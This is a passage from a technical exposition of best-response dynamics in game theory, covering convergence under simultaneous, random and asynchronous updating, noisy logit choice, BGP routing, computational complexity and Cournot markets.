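The proof that separable rules succeed starts by supposing that play keeps returning to some profiles that are not equilibria. Let x be the one with the highest potential. Whenever play is at x, the rule has a positive chance of drawing the sets in the crossing-out order. Consider the first set whose move changes the profile. All but one of its members have already had a turn at x and kept their actions, so only the remaining player can switch, which raises the potential. If the new profile is an equilibrium, play never returns to x. Otherwise, play also keeps returning to the new profile, which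 has a higher potential than x. Both cases contradict the choice of x.

For the other direction, Coucheney and colleagues constructed a potential game that defeats every rule without single-player sets. Take a prime number p larger than the number of players, and let each player choose a number from 0 to p − 1. Everybody's payoff is −h, where h is the remainder when the sum of the numbers is divided by p. A profile is an equilibrium if h is 0. Otherwise, every player's best response is to lower their own number by h, counting round from 0 to p − 1. If k players do this together, the new remainder is that of

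h − kh = (1 − k)h,

which is never 0 when k is between 2 and the number of players.

With three players and p = 5, a fifth of all profiles are equilibria, but if two randomly chosen players move at each step, the remainder alternates forever between 1 and 4 or between 2 and 3. Choosing the pair at random does not help, because every pair overshoots. A simpler counterexample works for a rule such as {1}, {2,3}. Player 1 has only one action, and players 2 and 3 play a coordination game in which they can swap mismatched actions forever.

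The theorem also needs unique best responses. Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both get 0 if they both choose B and 1 otherwise. At (A,A), each player is indifferent between A and B. If both switch to B at the same step, they reach (B,B), which is not an equilibrium. Play can keep returning to (B,B) even if each player often moves alone.

### Acting on outdated information

Players can also interfere with one another without moving at exactly the same time. In the random-clock model by Durand and colleagues, working out a best response takes time δ, so turns can overlap.

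Their algorithm uses a shared list of players who are satisfied with the current profile. A player whose clock rings does nothing if they are already on the list, and otherwise works out a best response. If they are already playing it, they join the list. If not, they switch to it, and the list restarts with only their name on it. Play ends when everyone is on the list.

Play is certain to converge only because the clocks ring independently. If two players' clocks in a coordination game always rang within δ of each other, the players could keep copying each other's old actions forever.

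To bound the average time in random potential games, Durand and colleagues compare real play with a more pessimistic process, in which every overlap wipes out all progress and play restarts at a fresh random potential. Even this process ends quickly if the clocks have the right speed. According to *Distributed best response dynamics with high playing rates in potential games*, a good choice for n players makes the probability of an overlap

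1 − log log n / log n,

which tends to 1 as n grows. For 250 players the formula gives 69 per cent, somewhat below the 78 per cent that worked best in simulations. At 78 per cent, about 1.5 turns begin in the time it takes to work out one best response. So much overlap is probably tolerable because most players who get a turn in a random potential game keep their action, and a turn that changes nothing cannot mislead anyone else.

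### How often players on a network should move

Inertia leads to an equilibrium with probability 1 in every potential game, but this may take a very long time. *Independent Lazy Better-Response Dynamics on Network Games* (Penna and Viennot, 2016) shows how the time depends on the probability p with which each player gets a turn at each step. In its basic game, each player chooses one of two actions and gets 1 for each neighbour who chooses the same one. A player switches only if more than half of their neighbours have chosen the other action. The potential, which here falls instead of rising, is the number of links between players with different actions.

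Let U be the number of players who want to switch, and Δ the largest number of links any player has. A player who wants to switch and does so alone removes at least one conflict on balance. If two neighbours in conflict both switch, however, the link between them stays in conflict, although each switch alone would have resolved it. Adding up the separate effects therefore overstates the improvement by 2 for each such link. There are at most ΔU/2 of these links, and both players move with probability p², so the expected change in the number of conflicts is at most

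−pU + 2p² × ΔU/2 = −pU(1 − pΔ).

If p is below 1/Δ, the number of conflicts falls on average at every step until play reaches an equilibrium. If play starts with m₀ conflicts, the expected time is at most

m₀ / (p(1 − pΔ)).

This bound is lowest at p = 1/(2Δ), where it equals 4Δm₀.

Simultaneous moves therefore save a lot of time only on sparse networks. If 10,000 players have four links each and get a turn with probability 1/8, about 1,250 of them get a turn at every step. In the two-road game, every driver affects every other driver, so Δ is n − 1. A probability below 1/Δ then gives a turn to little more than one driver per step on average.

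Penna and Viennot extend the bound to other network games in which each link is a two-player potential game. To replace Δ, they add up the largest possible potential on each of a player's links and take the highest such total over all players. The time can be very long if these totals are huge. This is unavoidable in general, because finding an equilibrium in some of these games is PLS-complete, so even a central computer is unlikely to do it quickly.

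Players can move more often if they first announce that they want to switch. Each then switches with a probability inversely proportional to one plus the number of conflicting neighbours who also want to switch. This removes the factor Δ from the bound. Penna and Viennot construct a network of n players made up of a tightly connected group followed by a chain of paths. Play on this network takes time proportional to n with announcements and to n^(3/2) without them.

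If players move too often, play can take exponentially long to settle, even in the basic game. Suppose there are 300 players on the left and 300 on the right, each linked to everyone on the other side, and p is ½. At the start, 200 players on the left play action 1 and 200 on the right play action 2. Those 400 players all want to switch, and about half of them get a turn. About 200 players on the left then play action 2 and about 200 on the right play action 1, so the two sides have swapped majorities and the same thing happens again.

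Random variation does not easily break this pattern. In general, it persists when a share 1/(2 − p) of each side plays that side's majority action. If the share drifts away from this value, the next step shrinks the difference to 1 − p times its size on average. Only an unusually large random difference can end the pattern, and the probability of one falls exponentially with the number of players.

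With n players on each side, Penna and Viennot prove that the expected time grows exponentially in a power of n if p is at least 1/nᶜ for some c below 1/3. Play is fast if p is slightly below 1/n. They leave open what happens between these two ranges.

### Wireless networks without a potential

An expected improvement at each step can be enough for convergence even in games without a potential. *Approximate Best-Response Dynamics in Random Interference Games* (Bistritz and Leshem, 2017) studies devices that each choose a radio channel for transmitting to a nearby device. Other transmissions on the same channel reduce the data rate, and nearer transmitters reduce it more. Two devices can interfere with each other's receivers to very different degrees, so most of these games have no potential, and some are not even weakly acyclic.

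At each step of their process, a randomly chosen device keeps its channel if the rate there is within ε of the best available. Otherwise it picks at random from the channels within ε/2 of the best. A device ignores its effect on others when it changes channel, so it might systematically pick channels where it does a lot of harm. Choosing at random makes this unlikely. Bistritz and Leshem prove that, in nearly all large networks with randomly placed devices, each move raises the total data rate on average, so the total acts as a potential.

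As the number of devices grows, the probability that play reaches an approximate equilibrium in finite time tends to 1. Interference with every device also becomes negligible at such an equilibrium. The theorem assumes that devices transmit over shorter distances as the network becomes denser, and that the number of devices per channel does not grow too fast. Only one device moves at a time in the theorem, so it does not show that the same results would hold if several moved together.

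### Noise and the highest potential

In the logit rule, a player chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the payoff it would give in the current environment. The larger β is, the rarer mistakes are. If one randomly chosen player revises at a time in a game with an exact potential Φ, Dán's lecture gives the long-run probability of profile a as

e^(βΦ(a)) / Σ_b e^(βΦ(b)),

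where the sum runs over all profiles b. As β grows, nearly all the probability goes to the profiles with the highest potential. With β = 5, a profile with a potential of 10 is about 148 times as likely as one with a potential of 9.

In 2010, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer showed that this selection can fail when subsets of players revise together. Their analysis uses the waste of a move, the payoff a player gives up by not choosing a best response. If several players revise together, their wastes add up. For large β, a move with waste w has probability roughly e^(−βw), so play tends to leave a profile by the route with the least total waste.

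A three-player game modelled on an example by Coucheney and colleagues shows the problem. All players get the same payoff, which depends on how many of them choose action 2.

| Players choosing action 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each player | 10 | 8 | 0 | 9 |

Everyone choosing action 1 ("all 1") is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing action 2 ("all 2"). If players revise one at a time, moving from "all 1" to "all 2" has a waste of 10, because one player gives up 2, another gives up 8, and the last gains by switching. Moving from "all 2" to "all 1" has a waste of 9, because one player gives up 9 and the others then gain by switching. The players are therefore at "all 1" nearly all the time when mistakes are rare.

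If any subset of players can revise at the same time, two players can leave "all 1" together. Each compares payoffs as if the others still play action 1, so each gives up only 2. The third player then gains by switching, so the total waste is 4. Returning to "all 1" still has a waste of 9, so the players now spend nearly all their time at "all 2", although it has a lower potential than "all 1".

For games with more equilibria, Alós-Ferrer and Netzer consider, for each profile, all the trees of moves that connect every other profile to it, and find the smallest total waste among those trees. The profiles for which this minimum is lowest are the stochastically stable ones, which keep a positive probability as mistakes become rare. Bosshard reports that in the original example by Coucheney and colleagues, the minimum is 9 for the equilibrium with the higher potential and 6 for the other.

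Noise selects strict equilibria under fairly broad conditions, even when several players can revise together. In a strict equilibrium, each player would lose by switching. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer (2016), in *On the convergence of logit-response to (strict) Nash equilibria*, prove that only strict equilibria are stochastically stable if best responses by one player at a time lead from every profile to a strict equilibrium and each player has some chance of revising alone. The proof starts with the tree of least total waste leading to any profile that is not a strict equilibrium. It adds a path of best responses, which has no waste, from that profile to a strict equilibrium, and removes the moves that the tree used to leave the profiles on this path. One of the removed moves led out of the strict equilibrium and so had positive waste, which means the new tree has less total waste.

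They also correct their 2010 theorem that play converges to Nash equilibria in games with a best-response potential. Its proof requires unique best responses. The game in which both players get 0 only at (B,B) is a counterexample, because all four profiles are stochastically stable if both players can revise together.

In some games, noise still selects the profile with the highest potential when subsets of players revise together. Coucheney and colleagues prove this for two-player games with an exact potential and unique best responses, provided each player can also revise alone. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer, in *Robust stochastic stability*, prove it for symmetric two-action games in which action 2 becomes more attractive as more of the other players choose it. The three-player game above does not meet this condition, because the gain from choosing action 2 is −2 if neither of the other players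 chooses it, −8 if one does and 9 if both do.

Making joint revisions rare enough also restores the selection. Dán describes a 2012 result by Jason Marden and Jeff Shamma showing that if each player revises independently with probability e^(−βm), then for large enough m the stochastically stable profiles are those with the highest potential. Each additional player in a joint move adds m to the move's waste. In the three-player game, this raises the waste of the joint route out of "all 1" from 4 to 4 + m, so "all 1" is selected again once m is above 5.

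### What joint revision can cost

Penna (2018), in *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics*, measures how much worse outcomes can become when any subset of players may revise. One example is the job scheduling game, where social cost is the load on the busiest of m identical machines. The table gives worst-case ratios of this cost to the lowest possible cost. The bound of 3/2 comes from earlier work by Arash Asadpour and Amin Saberi.

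| Outcome | One player revises at a time | All Nash equilibria, without noise | Any subset can revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst selected | at most 3/2 | 2m/(m + 1) | m |
| Best selected | 1 | 1 | 2m/(m + 1) |

Noise improves the worst outcome if players revise one at a time, but can make it much worse if they revise together. For example, when nine drivers choose between two identical roads, five use one road and four use the other in equilibrium. A driver on the busier road has a delay of 5, which would stay the same after switching. All five can therefore switch together without waste, which puts all nine drivers on one road. From there, any group can move to the empty road without waste, so every profile is stochastically stable, including those with all nine drivers on the same road.

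This example depends on ties. With ten drivers, any driver who left an even split would be worse off, so noise selects even splits whether or not drivers revise together. Penna notes that with unique best responses, joint revision cannot lead to anything worse than the worst Nash equilibrium.

The results also cover the limit in which mistakes become vanishingly rare while the chance of joint revision stays fixed. The same profiles are stochastically stable however small that chance is. Penna therefore considers the bounds too pessimistic in some cases, because players who rarely revise together should behave much as they do when revising one at a time.

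Ties also matter in a network where two players share the cost of links. Each player's direct link to the destination costs 2, and the link between the players costs 1. If both go direct, each pays 2. Either could instead go through the other and still pay 2, which would reduce the total cost from 4 to 3. But if both do so at the same step, they use all three links and the total rises to 5. This profile is not an equilibrium, yet it is stochastically stable.

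Joint revision does no such harm when all players choose between parallel links to the same destination and one link is cheaper than the others. Penna proves that noise then selects the profile in which everyone uses the cheapest link, even though the worst equilibrium can cost n times as much. In the earlier example with links costing 100, 99 and 10, players without noise could get stuck on the 99 link. With rare mistakes, they would spend nearly all their time on the 10 link, even if any subset of them could revise together.

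## Games that reach equilibrium under every schedule

The convergence results so far all restrict who moves when: players take turns, movers are chosen at random, or players who affect one another never move together. In some games, play reaches an equilibrium from every starting profile without these restrictions, whichever group moves at each step, as long as the schedule is fair, meaning that every player keeps getting turns. This property is useful in networks where nobody controls the timing, but few games have it. Games with no pure Nash equilibrium lack it, and so do games with unique best responses and more than one equilibrium.

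### Why two equilibria are too many

Jaggard and colleagues prove that if a game with unique best responses has two or more pure Nash equilibria, some fair schedule makes play oscillate forever from some starting profile.

In the coordination game where two players copy each other, simultaneous updating can keep play from ever reaching equilibrium. If the players start with different actions and always move together, they swap actions forever. At any point, a move by one player alone would bring play to an equilibrium, and which equilibrium depends on who moves.

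For any game with two equilibria, the proof constructs a fair schedule under which play never reaches an equilibrium. A profile is committed to an equilibrium if every fair schedule leads from it to that equilibrium, and uncommitted otherwise. Each equilibrium is committed to itself, so play that keeps returning to uncommitted profiles never reaches an equilibrium.

The main tool is the fact that two committed profiles that differ only in one player's action are committed to the same equilibrium. If that player moves first, alone, play goes from both profiles to the same profile, because the player's best response depends only on the others' actions. From there, play reaches the same equilibrium.

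An uncommitted profile must therefore exist. Changing one player's action at a time gives a sequence of profiles from one equilibrium to the other. If every profile in the sequence were committed, they would all be committed to the same equilibrium, but the first and last are committed to different ones.

It remains to show that, from any uncommitted profile x, we can give any player i a turn and still be at an uncommitted profile afterwards. Suppose we cannot, so that play is always at a committed profile once i has had a turn.

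- Compare the groups containing i that could move at x. Adding one player to a group changes only that player's action in the resulting profile. All these groups therefore lead to profiles committed to the same equilibrium, say e.
- Now suppose a group without i moves first and takes play to x′. If i had joined them, play would have reached a profile v committed to e. Since x′ and v differ only in i's action, a move by i alone leads from both to the same profile, which must be committed to e. Comparing groups as before, every group containing i leads from x′ to a profile committed to e.
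- The same argument applies after any number of moves without i. Whenever i finally gets a turn, play is committed to e. Every fair schedule gives i a turn, so x was committed to e all along, which is a contradiction.

The schedule can therefore give turns to players 1, 2, …, n and then start again, returning to an uncommitted profile each time. This may require several players to move together. If only one player moves at a time, the theorem fails, because potential games with many equilibria then always converge.

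The idea of keeping two outcomes open comes from distributed computing. In 1985, Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that no protocol can guarantee that computers will agree on a value if messages can take any length of time and even one computer may fail. They found a starting point from which the computers could agree on either 0 or 1, and showed that unlucky timing can keep both values possible. Jaggard and colleagues point out that neither theorem implies the other. Failures make agreement hard because a failed computer can't be distinguished from a slow one. Without failures, one computer can wait to hear from all the others, choose a value and announce it. Best responders never fail, but they cannot follow such a plan because they only react to what the others last did.

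Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem no longer holds when players can remember two periods, but Jaggard and colleagues prove theirs for any fixed length of memory, provided players ignore their own past actions. Their theorem fails if players can remember the whole of play. For example, suppose player 2 copies player 1, and player 1 plays action 2 if player 2 has ever switched from 1 to 2, and action 1 otherwise. Then both (1,1) and (2,2) are resting points, and play always reaches one of them.

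The theorem also requires unique best responses. In a game where two players both get 0 at (B,B) and 1 at the other three profiles, those three are all equilibria. If players switch only when they gain, play leaves (B,B) as soon as anyone gets a turn and then stops.

Many real systems have two stable states. Two logic gates that each output 1 only when the other outputs 0 form a simple memory cell, with one stable state for each value of the stored bit. If both outputs start at 0 and the gates always update together, they switch between 0 and 1 forever. The same can happen when people choose between two technologies and want to match the majority of their friends. There is an equilibrium where everyone uses the first technology and another where everyone uses the second, so in any network with at least one friendship, some timing of decisions keeps people switching.

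### Limits on waiting

A game must have a single equilibrium to reach equilibrium under every schedule, but this condition is not sufficient. The worked game modelled on an example by Heinrich and colleagues has only one equilibrium and still cycles when players update in the order 1-2-3.

The schedules in the theorem can make players wait a long time for a turn. A limit on this wait can prevent oscillation only if the limit is short. Dolev, Erdmann and colleagues (2016) prove in *Stateless Computation* that n players in a game with two equilibria can oscillate even if everyone moves at least once in every n − 1 steps. Their proof tracks both the profile and how many more steps each player can wait.

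No stronger result is possible in general. Suppose each of n players does best to play 1 if everyone else plays 1, and to play 2 otherwise. The equilibria are "all 1" and "all 2". Once two players play 2, everyone's best response is 2, and play ends at "all 2". Play can therefore oscillate only if exactly one player is at 2 after every step. That player must switch back to 1 in the same step that exactly one other player switches to 2. Each step therefore adds only one new mover, so at most r + 1 different players can move in r consecutive steps. With ten players, play can oscillate if every player must move at least once in every nine steps, but it always converges if the limit is eight steps or fewer.

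A game with one equilibrium may fail to reach it only under schedules that make some player wait a very long time for a turn. An early version of the paper by Jaggard and colleagues constructs a game with n players and two actions each, in which players 3 to n move round a closed loop of profiles. Players 1 and 2 can safely take turns only at one point on the loop. If both take turns elsewhere during the same lap, play leaves the loop and ends at the equilibrium. A schedule that keeps play on the loop must therefore make at least one of them wait a full lap. For large n, the loop can have at least 0.3 × 2ⁿ⁻² profiles, which for 22 players would be more than 300,000. Tests that use only realistic waiting times would therefore not detect that such a game can fail to reach equilibrium.

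### Deleting actions that are never best responses

*Best-Response Mechanisms* (Nisan, Schapira and colleagues, 2011) identifies a class of games that converge under every fair schedule. An action is never a best response if, whatever the other players do, the player has a better one. Players who follow best responses never switch to such an action, so we can delete it. The other players then have fewer combinations of actions to respond to, and some of their own actions may now never be best responses either. If repeated deletion leaves a single profile, the game is solvable by elimination, and that profile is its only equilibrium.

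We can see why play converges by dividing it into rounds, each lasting until everyone has had at least one turn. By the end of the first round, the player whose actions we deleted first has stopped playing them for good. Nobody faces those actions during the second round, so the player whose actions we deleted next gives theirs up too. If elimination takes ℓ deletions, play reaches the equilibrium within ℓ rounds. Ferraioli and Penna (2012), in *Imperfect best-response mechanisms*, note that ℓ is at most n(m − 1) for n players with up to m actions each.

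Their paper contains a chain game that illustrates this. With three players, it has the following best responses.

| Player | Best response is 2 if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | – |
| 2 | player 1 plays 2 | 1 |
| 3 | players 1 and 2 both play 2 | 1 |

Action 1 is never a best response for player 1, so we delete it. Action 2 is then always player 2's best response, so we delete player 2's action 1. Action 2 is then always player 3's best response too, which leaves only (2,2,2). The next table shows play from (1,2,2) in the order 3-2-1, the slowest order for this game.

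| Round | After player 3's turn | After player 2's turn | After player 1's turn | Action given up for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1,2,1) | (1,1,1) | (2,1,1) | player 1's action 1 |
| 2 | (2,1,1) | (2,2,1) | (2,2,1) | player 2's action 1 |
| 3 | (2,2,2) | (2,2,2) | (2,2,2) | player 3's action 1 |

Players 2 and 3 start with their equilibrium actions, switch away from them and later return to them. Simultaneous updating also takes three rounds from this start, with one step per round. In the order 1-2-3, play reaches equilibrium after the first move.

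Solvable games need not be potential games. Suppose player 1 always prefers action 2, but players 2 and 3 play matching pennies while player 1 plays action 1. Players 2 and 3 then cycle until player 1 gets a turn. A fair schedule guarantees that the cycle ends, but in a potential game it could not occur at all. Conversely, the coordination game has a potential but is not solvable, because each action is a best response to itself.

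One application is Internet routing, where independent networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) and each repeatedly picks the best route its neighbours currently offer. *Interdomain Routing and Games*, by Levin, Schapira and Zohar, models this as best response dynamics with unpredictable timing. The chain game can arise in this setting when three networks can each send traffic either through the previous network in a chain or through a backup. Each prefers the route along the whole chain, but prefers the backup if any earlier network has left the chain.

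Some preferences prevent BGP from converging, as in the cycle of six rerouting decisions that Fabrikant and colleagues describe. But Ferraioli and Penna explain that a standard model of commercial relationships, in which networks carry traffic only to or from their paying customers, leads to solvable games, so routes settle regardless of the timing of updates.

Nisan and colleagues also ask whether a player could gain by departing from best responses while everyone else plays them. In a solvable game, a player cannot gain this way if, for some order of deletions, the equilibrium is that player's best remaining profile when their own strategies are first due to be deleted. *Best-Response Auctions* (2011), by the same researchers, shows that repeated best responses are also in bidders' own interest in several auctions, including the generalised second-price auction.

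### When players make mistakes

Ferraioli and Penna study solvable games in which a player who gets a turn fails to choose a best response with probability at most p. Under some schedules, even very rare mistakes can keep play away from equilibrium nearly all the time.

The chain game for n players shows this. For three players, the schedule repeats the turns 1, 2, 1, 3, and for four players it repeats 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Each extra player doubles the schedule's length. Between any two turns of a player other than the last, someone further along the chain gets a turn. If a player mistakenly plays action 1, someone further along responds by playing 1 too before the mistake can be corrected. The error passes along the chain until it reaches the last player, who moves only once per repetition.

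With 20 players, the schedule has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 turns. Suppose players mistakenly choose 1 instead of 2 once in 100,000 turns and make no other mistakes. A repetition of the schedule then has about a 0.5 per cent chance of containing no mistakes. If it contains any, the last player ends the repetition playing 1. In the order 1, 2, …, 20, a round has only 20 turns and contains no mistakes 99.98 per cent of the time.

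Ferraioli and Penna also claim that play is unlikely to have visited the equilibrium at any earlier time. Their proof bounds only the probability that play is at the equilibrium at a given step, and the stronger claim is false if play continues long enough. Each repetition has the same small chance of being free of mistakes, so play eventually visits the equilibrium with probability 1.

Mistakes do little harm if nobody waits long. Suppose everyone gets a turn within any R steps and at most η players move together. The first ℓR steps contain at most ηRℓ turns, so play is at the equilibrium after them with a probability of at least

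1 − ηpRℓ.

For the 20 players moving in order, R and ℓ are 20 and η is 1, so the bound gives at least 99.6 per cent. Under the doubling schedule, R is so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

Mistakes can also make it worthwhile to depart from best responses. In one two-player example, the column player gets 1 at the equilibrium but would get a large payoff by playing "right" while the row player mistakenly plays "bottom". A best responder switches to "right" only after seeing the mistake, which may be too late. If the payoff is large enough, always playing "right" earns more on average.

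### Delayed information

The schedules so far let any group move at any step, but everyone sees the result immediately. On the Internet, news of a change takes time to arrive. In *Asynchronous Best-Reply Dynamics*, Nisan, Schapira and Zohar (2008) studied players whose messages may arrive late or not at all. Engelberg, Fabrikant and colleagues (2013) used a related model in *Best-Response Dynamics Out of Sync*, where messages can take any length of time but each sender's messages always arrive in order. Players respond to the latest action they have heard about from each other player.

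Play still converges in games solvable by elimination, because newer messages eventually replace outdated ones. Engelberg and colleagues prove that, if best responses are unique and there are either only two players or only two actions per player, these are the only games in which play converges under every fair schedule of messages.

With two players, the same is true without delays. Deletion stops when the only actions left are those in the loops where alternating play can end. Play can then fail to converge under alternating updating if any loop is a best-response cycle, or under simultaneous updating if there are two equilibria. Wiese and Heinrich's formula for the share of convergent games with one equilibrium therefore also gives the share of two-player games that converge under every fair schedule. With m actions per player, this share is (2m − 1)/m², or 75 per cent for two actions,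 19 per cent for ten and 2 per cent for 100.

With three players, delays can make a difference, as in this game.

| Player | Best response is 2 if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | players 2 and 3 both play 2 | 1 |
| 2 | player 1 plays 2 and player 3 plays 1 | 1 |
| 3 | player 1 or player 2 plays 2, or both do | 1 |

Every action is a best response in some environment, so there is nothing to delete. Yet without delays, every fair schedule leads to the only equilibrium, (1,1,1). To check this, list the profiles in the order

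(2,1,1), (2,2,1), (1,2,1), (1,2,2), (2,2,2), (2,1,2), (1,1,2), (1,1,1).

Whichever group moves, any change takes play further along the list, so play changes at most seven times.

When messages are delayed, play can return to where it started. Engelberg and colleagues use a simplified model in which players tell one another their current actions one at a time. They prove that any oscillation in this model can also occur with delayed messages.

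1. Player 2 switches to 1 and tells both others. Player 1 then switches to 1 but tells only player 3, who also switches to 1 and tells only player 2.
2. Play is now at the equilibrium, but player 2 still thinks player 1 plays 2. Player 2 therefore switches back to 2 and tells both others.
3. Player 1 still thinks player 3 plays 2, and so switches back to 2 and tells player 3, who does the same. Everyone then tells everyone else their current action, and the process starts again.

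Of the 4,096 best-response tables for three players with two actions each, 968 (24 per cent) are solvable by elimination, and only these converge to equilibrium whatever the delays.

### How hard it is to check a game

For a small game without delays, a computer can list all the profiles and look for a cycle that some fair schedule could follow. But the number of profiles grows exponentially with the number of players, and in general there is no practical shortcut. Jaggard and colleagues conjectured that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the input describes best responses compactly instead of listing them all, and Engelberg and colleagues proved it. A PSPACE-complete problem is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer needs exponential time.

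| Class of schedule | Difficulty of checking convergence |
|---|---|
| Any groups, no delays | PSPACE-complete, but quick for a fixed number of players |
| Random groups, no delays | PSPACE-complete |
| Delayed messages | Undecidable for 11 players, but quick for two |

When random groups of players update, the question is whether play converges with probability 1. Engelberg and colleagues treat this as equivalent to weak acyclicity, although joint moves can also lead out of a trap, as in the earlier four-player game that converges with inertia. Limiting how long players can wait between updates does not make convergence easier to check. Dolev and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for every limit, including simultaneous updating, in a wider model where a player can send different signals to different neighbours.

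When messages can be delayed, no algorithm can determine for every 11-player game whether play always reaches equilibrium. The number of undelivered messages can grow without limit, so they can serve as a computer's memory. Engelberg and colleagues construct games in which play imitates a computer program and always converges if and only if the program always halts. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no general method can settle questions of this kind.

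Jaggard and colleagues also prove that, without delays, n players who have two actions each and know only their own payoffs may have to exchange a number of bits proportional to 2ⁿ to find out whether their game always converges. In the proof, players 3 to n again travel round an exponentially long loop, and players 1 and 2 each have a private list of points on it. Play can oscillate only if the lists share a point, and checking whether two long lists overlap can require sending about as many bits as there are points on the loop.

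Delays make this task easier. In games where each player has two actions and best responses are unique, players only need to check whether elimination solves the game, and each can tell from their own payoffs which of their actions to delete. With five actions per player, the communication required is exponential again.

The same shortcut works for circuits with delays between gates. Each gate has two possible outputs and usually few inputs, so a computer can quickly tell which outputs to delete, and thus whether the circuit always settles. Engelberg and colleagues leave open whether checking is also tractable for potential games.

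## Continuous and ordered actions

Nearly all the games so far have had finite lists of actions, but a firm deciding how much to produce can choose any quantity in a range. In such games, play usually approaches an equilibrium without reaching it exactly, so convergence means the distance to equilibrium shrinks to zero.

### Cournot's market

The standard example is Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of firms that sell the same product. Each firm chooses a quantity, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 110 minus total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. A firm that produces q while the others together produce R earns (100 − R − q)q. Its best response is therefore

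q = 50 − R/2,

or zero if R is more than 100. With n firms, the only equilibrium is for each to produce 100/(n + 1). Four firms produce 20 each, and the price is 30.

Under simultaneous updating, each firm's next deviation from equilibrium is −½ times the sum of the others' current deviations. Each step therefore multiplies the list of deviations by a matrix with zeros on the diagonal and −½ everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −(n − 1)/2, so differences between firms' deviations halve at each step, while the deviation of total output is multiplied by −(n − 1)/2.

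With two firms this factor is −½, so play converges. With three it is −1, and total output overshoots its equilibrium value by the same amount every round unless it starts there. With four it is −1.5, and the overshooting grows. Theocharis published this result in 1960, but Tord Palander had made the same argument by 1939, as Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz point out in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered*.

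The deviations cannot grow forever, because outputs cannot be negative. Cánovas and colleagues show that when more than four firms have equal costs, play ends in a two-step cycle unless total output starts exactly at its equilibrium value. In this cycle, all firms produce nothing and then each produces the monopoly output, which is 50 here. In the next table, four firms end in the same cycle when they all move at once, but approach equilibrium when they move in a fixed cyclic order.

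| Round | Simultaneous: output of each firm | Potential | Cyclic: outputs of firms 1 to 4 | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 3,840 | 24, 24, 24, 24 | 3,840 |
| 1 | 14 | 3,640 | 14, 19, 21.5, 22.8 | 3,973 |
| 2 | 29 | 3,190 | 18.4, 18.7, 20.1, 21.4 | 3,996 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 2,178 | 19.9, 19.3, 19.7, 20.6 | 3,999 |
| 4 | 40.25 | −101 | 20.2, 19.8, 19.7, 20.1 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 20.2, 20.0, 19.8, 20.0 | 4,000 |
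| 6 | 50 | −5,000 | 20.1, 20.0, 19.9, 20.0 | 4,000 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 20.0, 20.0, 20.0, 20.0 | 4,000 |

Unequal costs can change the outcome. In one example by Cánovas and colleagues, the price is 1 minus total output. Three firms have unit costs of 0.8, and the fourth has a unit cost of 0.2. If all four start at zero output, simultaneous play settles with only the low-cost firm producing, because its monopoly price of 0.6 is below the other firms' costs. If the other three firms' unit costs are 0.5 instead, play from the same start approaches a two-step cycle in which those firms produce nothing every other period and the low-cost firm's output alternates between 0.1 and 0.4.

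### Why taking turns works for any number of firms

The potential in the table is

Φ = 100 Σᵢ qᵢ − Σᵢ qᵢ² − Σᵢ<ⱼ qᵢqⱼ.

When one firm changes its output, Φ changes by the same amount as that firm's profit. Φ is strictly concave, so it has a single peak, which is the equilibrium.

A rising potential is enough for convergence in a finite game, but with continuous actions it could rise by ever smaller amounts without getting near its peak. This cannot happen here, because a firm that changes its output by Δ raises Φ by at least Δ². In the table, Φ starts 160 below its peak, so the squares of all later moves add up to at most 160. The moves therefore shrink towards zero, and every firm gets ever closer to its best response. Only the equilibrium has every firm at a best response, so play converges to it. The same argument works for any number of firms and any starting outputs.

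### Two methods for solving linear equations

When all firms produce, the equilibrium conditions are n linear equations, 2qᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ qⱼ = 100. Simultaneous best responses are the Jacobi method, a classic iterative method that solves each equation i for qᵢ using the old values of all the other quantities. Cyclic best responses are the Gauss–Seidel method, another classic iterative method, which uses each new value as soon as it is available.

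Gentil and Bhaya (2026), in *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks*, use this correspondence to study rival campaigns trying to shift opinions in a social network. Each campaign chooses its effort to bring the next period's opinions close to its own goal, with a penalty that grows with the square of that effort. This game has a concave quadratic potential. Let S be the symmetric matrix of the equilibrium equations and D its diagonal part. For given opinions, cyclic updating always converges, but simultaneous updating converges from every start exactly when all eigenvalues of 2D − S are positive, which is always true with two players.

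In Cournot's market, 2D − S has eigenvalues 3 and 3 − n, so play again converges only for two firms. Play can converge with more campaigns if effort is expensive or if the campaigns influence different people. How much their goals conflict affects where the equilibrium is, but not whether play converges. Gentil and Bhaya also warn that if campaigns make only one round of updates before opinions change, both schedules need a further stability test, because the equilibrium moves while the campaigns adjust.

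The guarantee for cyclic updating depends on S being symmetric, which means that any two players affect each other's incentives equally. Without symmetry, simultaneous play can succeed where cyclic play fails. Suppose three players choose any real numbers and have these best responses:

x₁ = 2x₃ − 2x₂, x₂ = −x₁ − x₃, x₃ = −2x₁ − 2x₂.

The only equilibrium is (0,0,0).

| Round | Simultaneous | Order 1-2-3 |
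|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| 1 | (0, −2, −4) | (0, −1, 2) |
| 2 | (−4, 4, 4) | (6, −8, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (24, −28, 8) |

Simultaneous play reaches the equilibrium within three steps from every start, while the rotation moves ever further away. The opposite rotation, 1-3-2, also diverges.

The update order can also matter in more complicated settings. Handwerker, Thömmes and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise*, study players who jointly steer a randomly disturbed system and repeatedly improve their control rules. They show that with three or more players, the order can determine whether play that starts near an equilibrium converges to it.

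### When best responses contract

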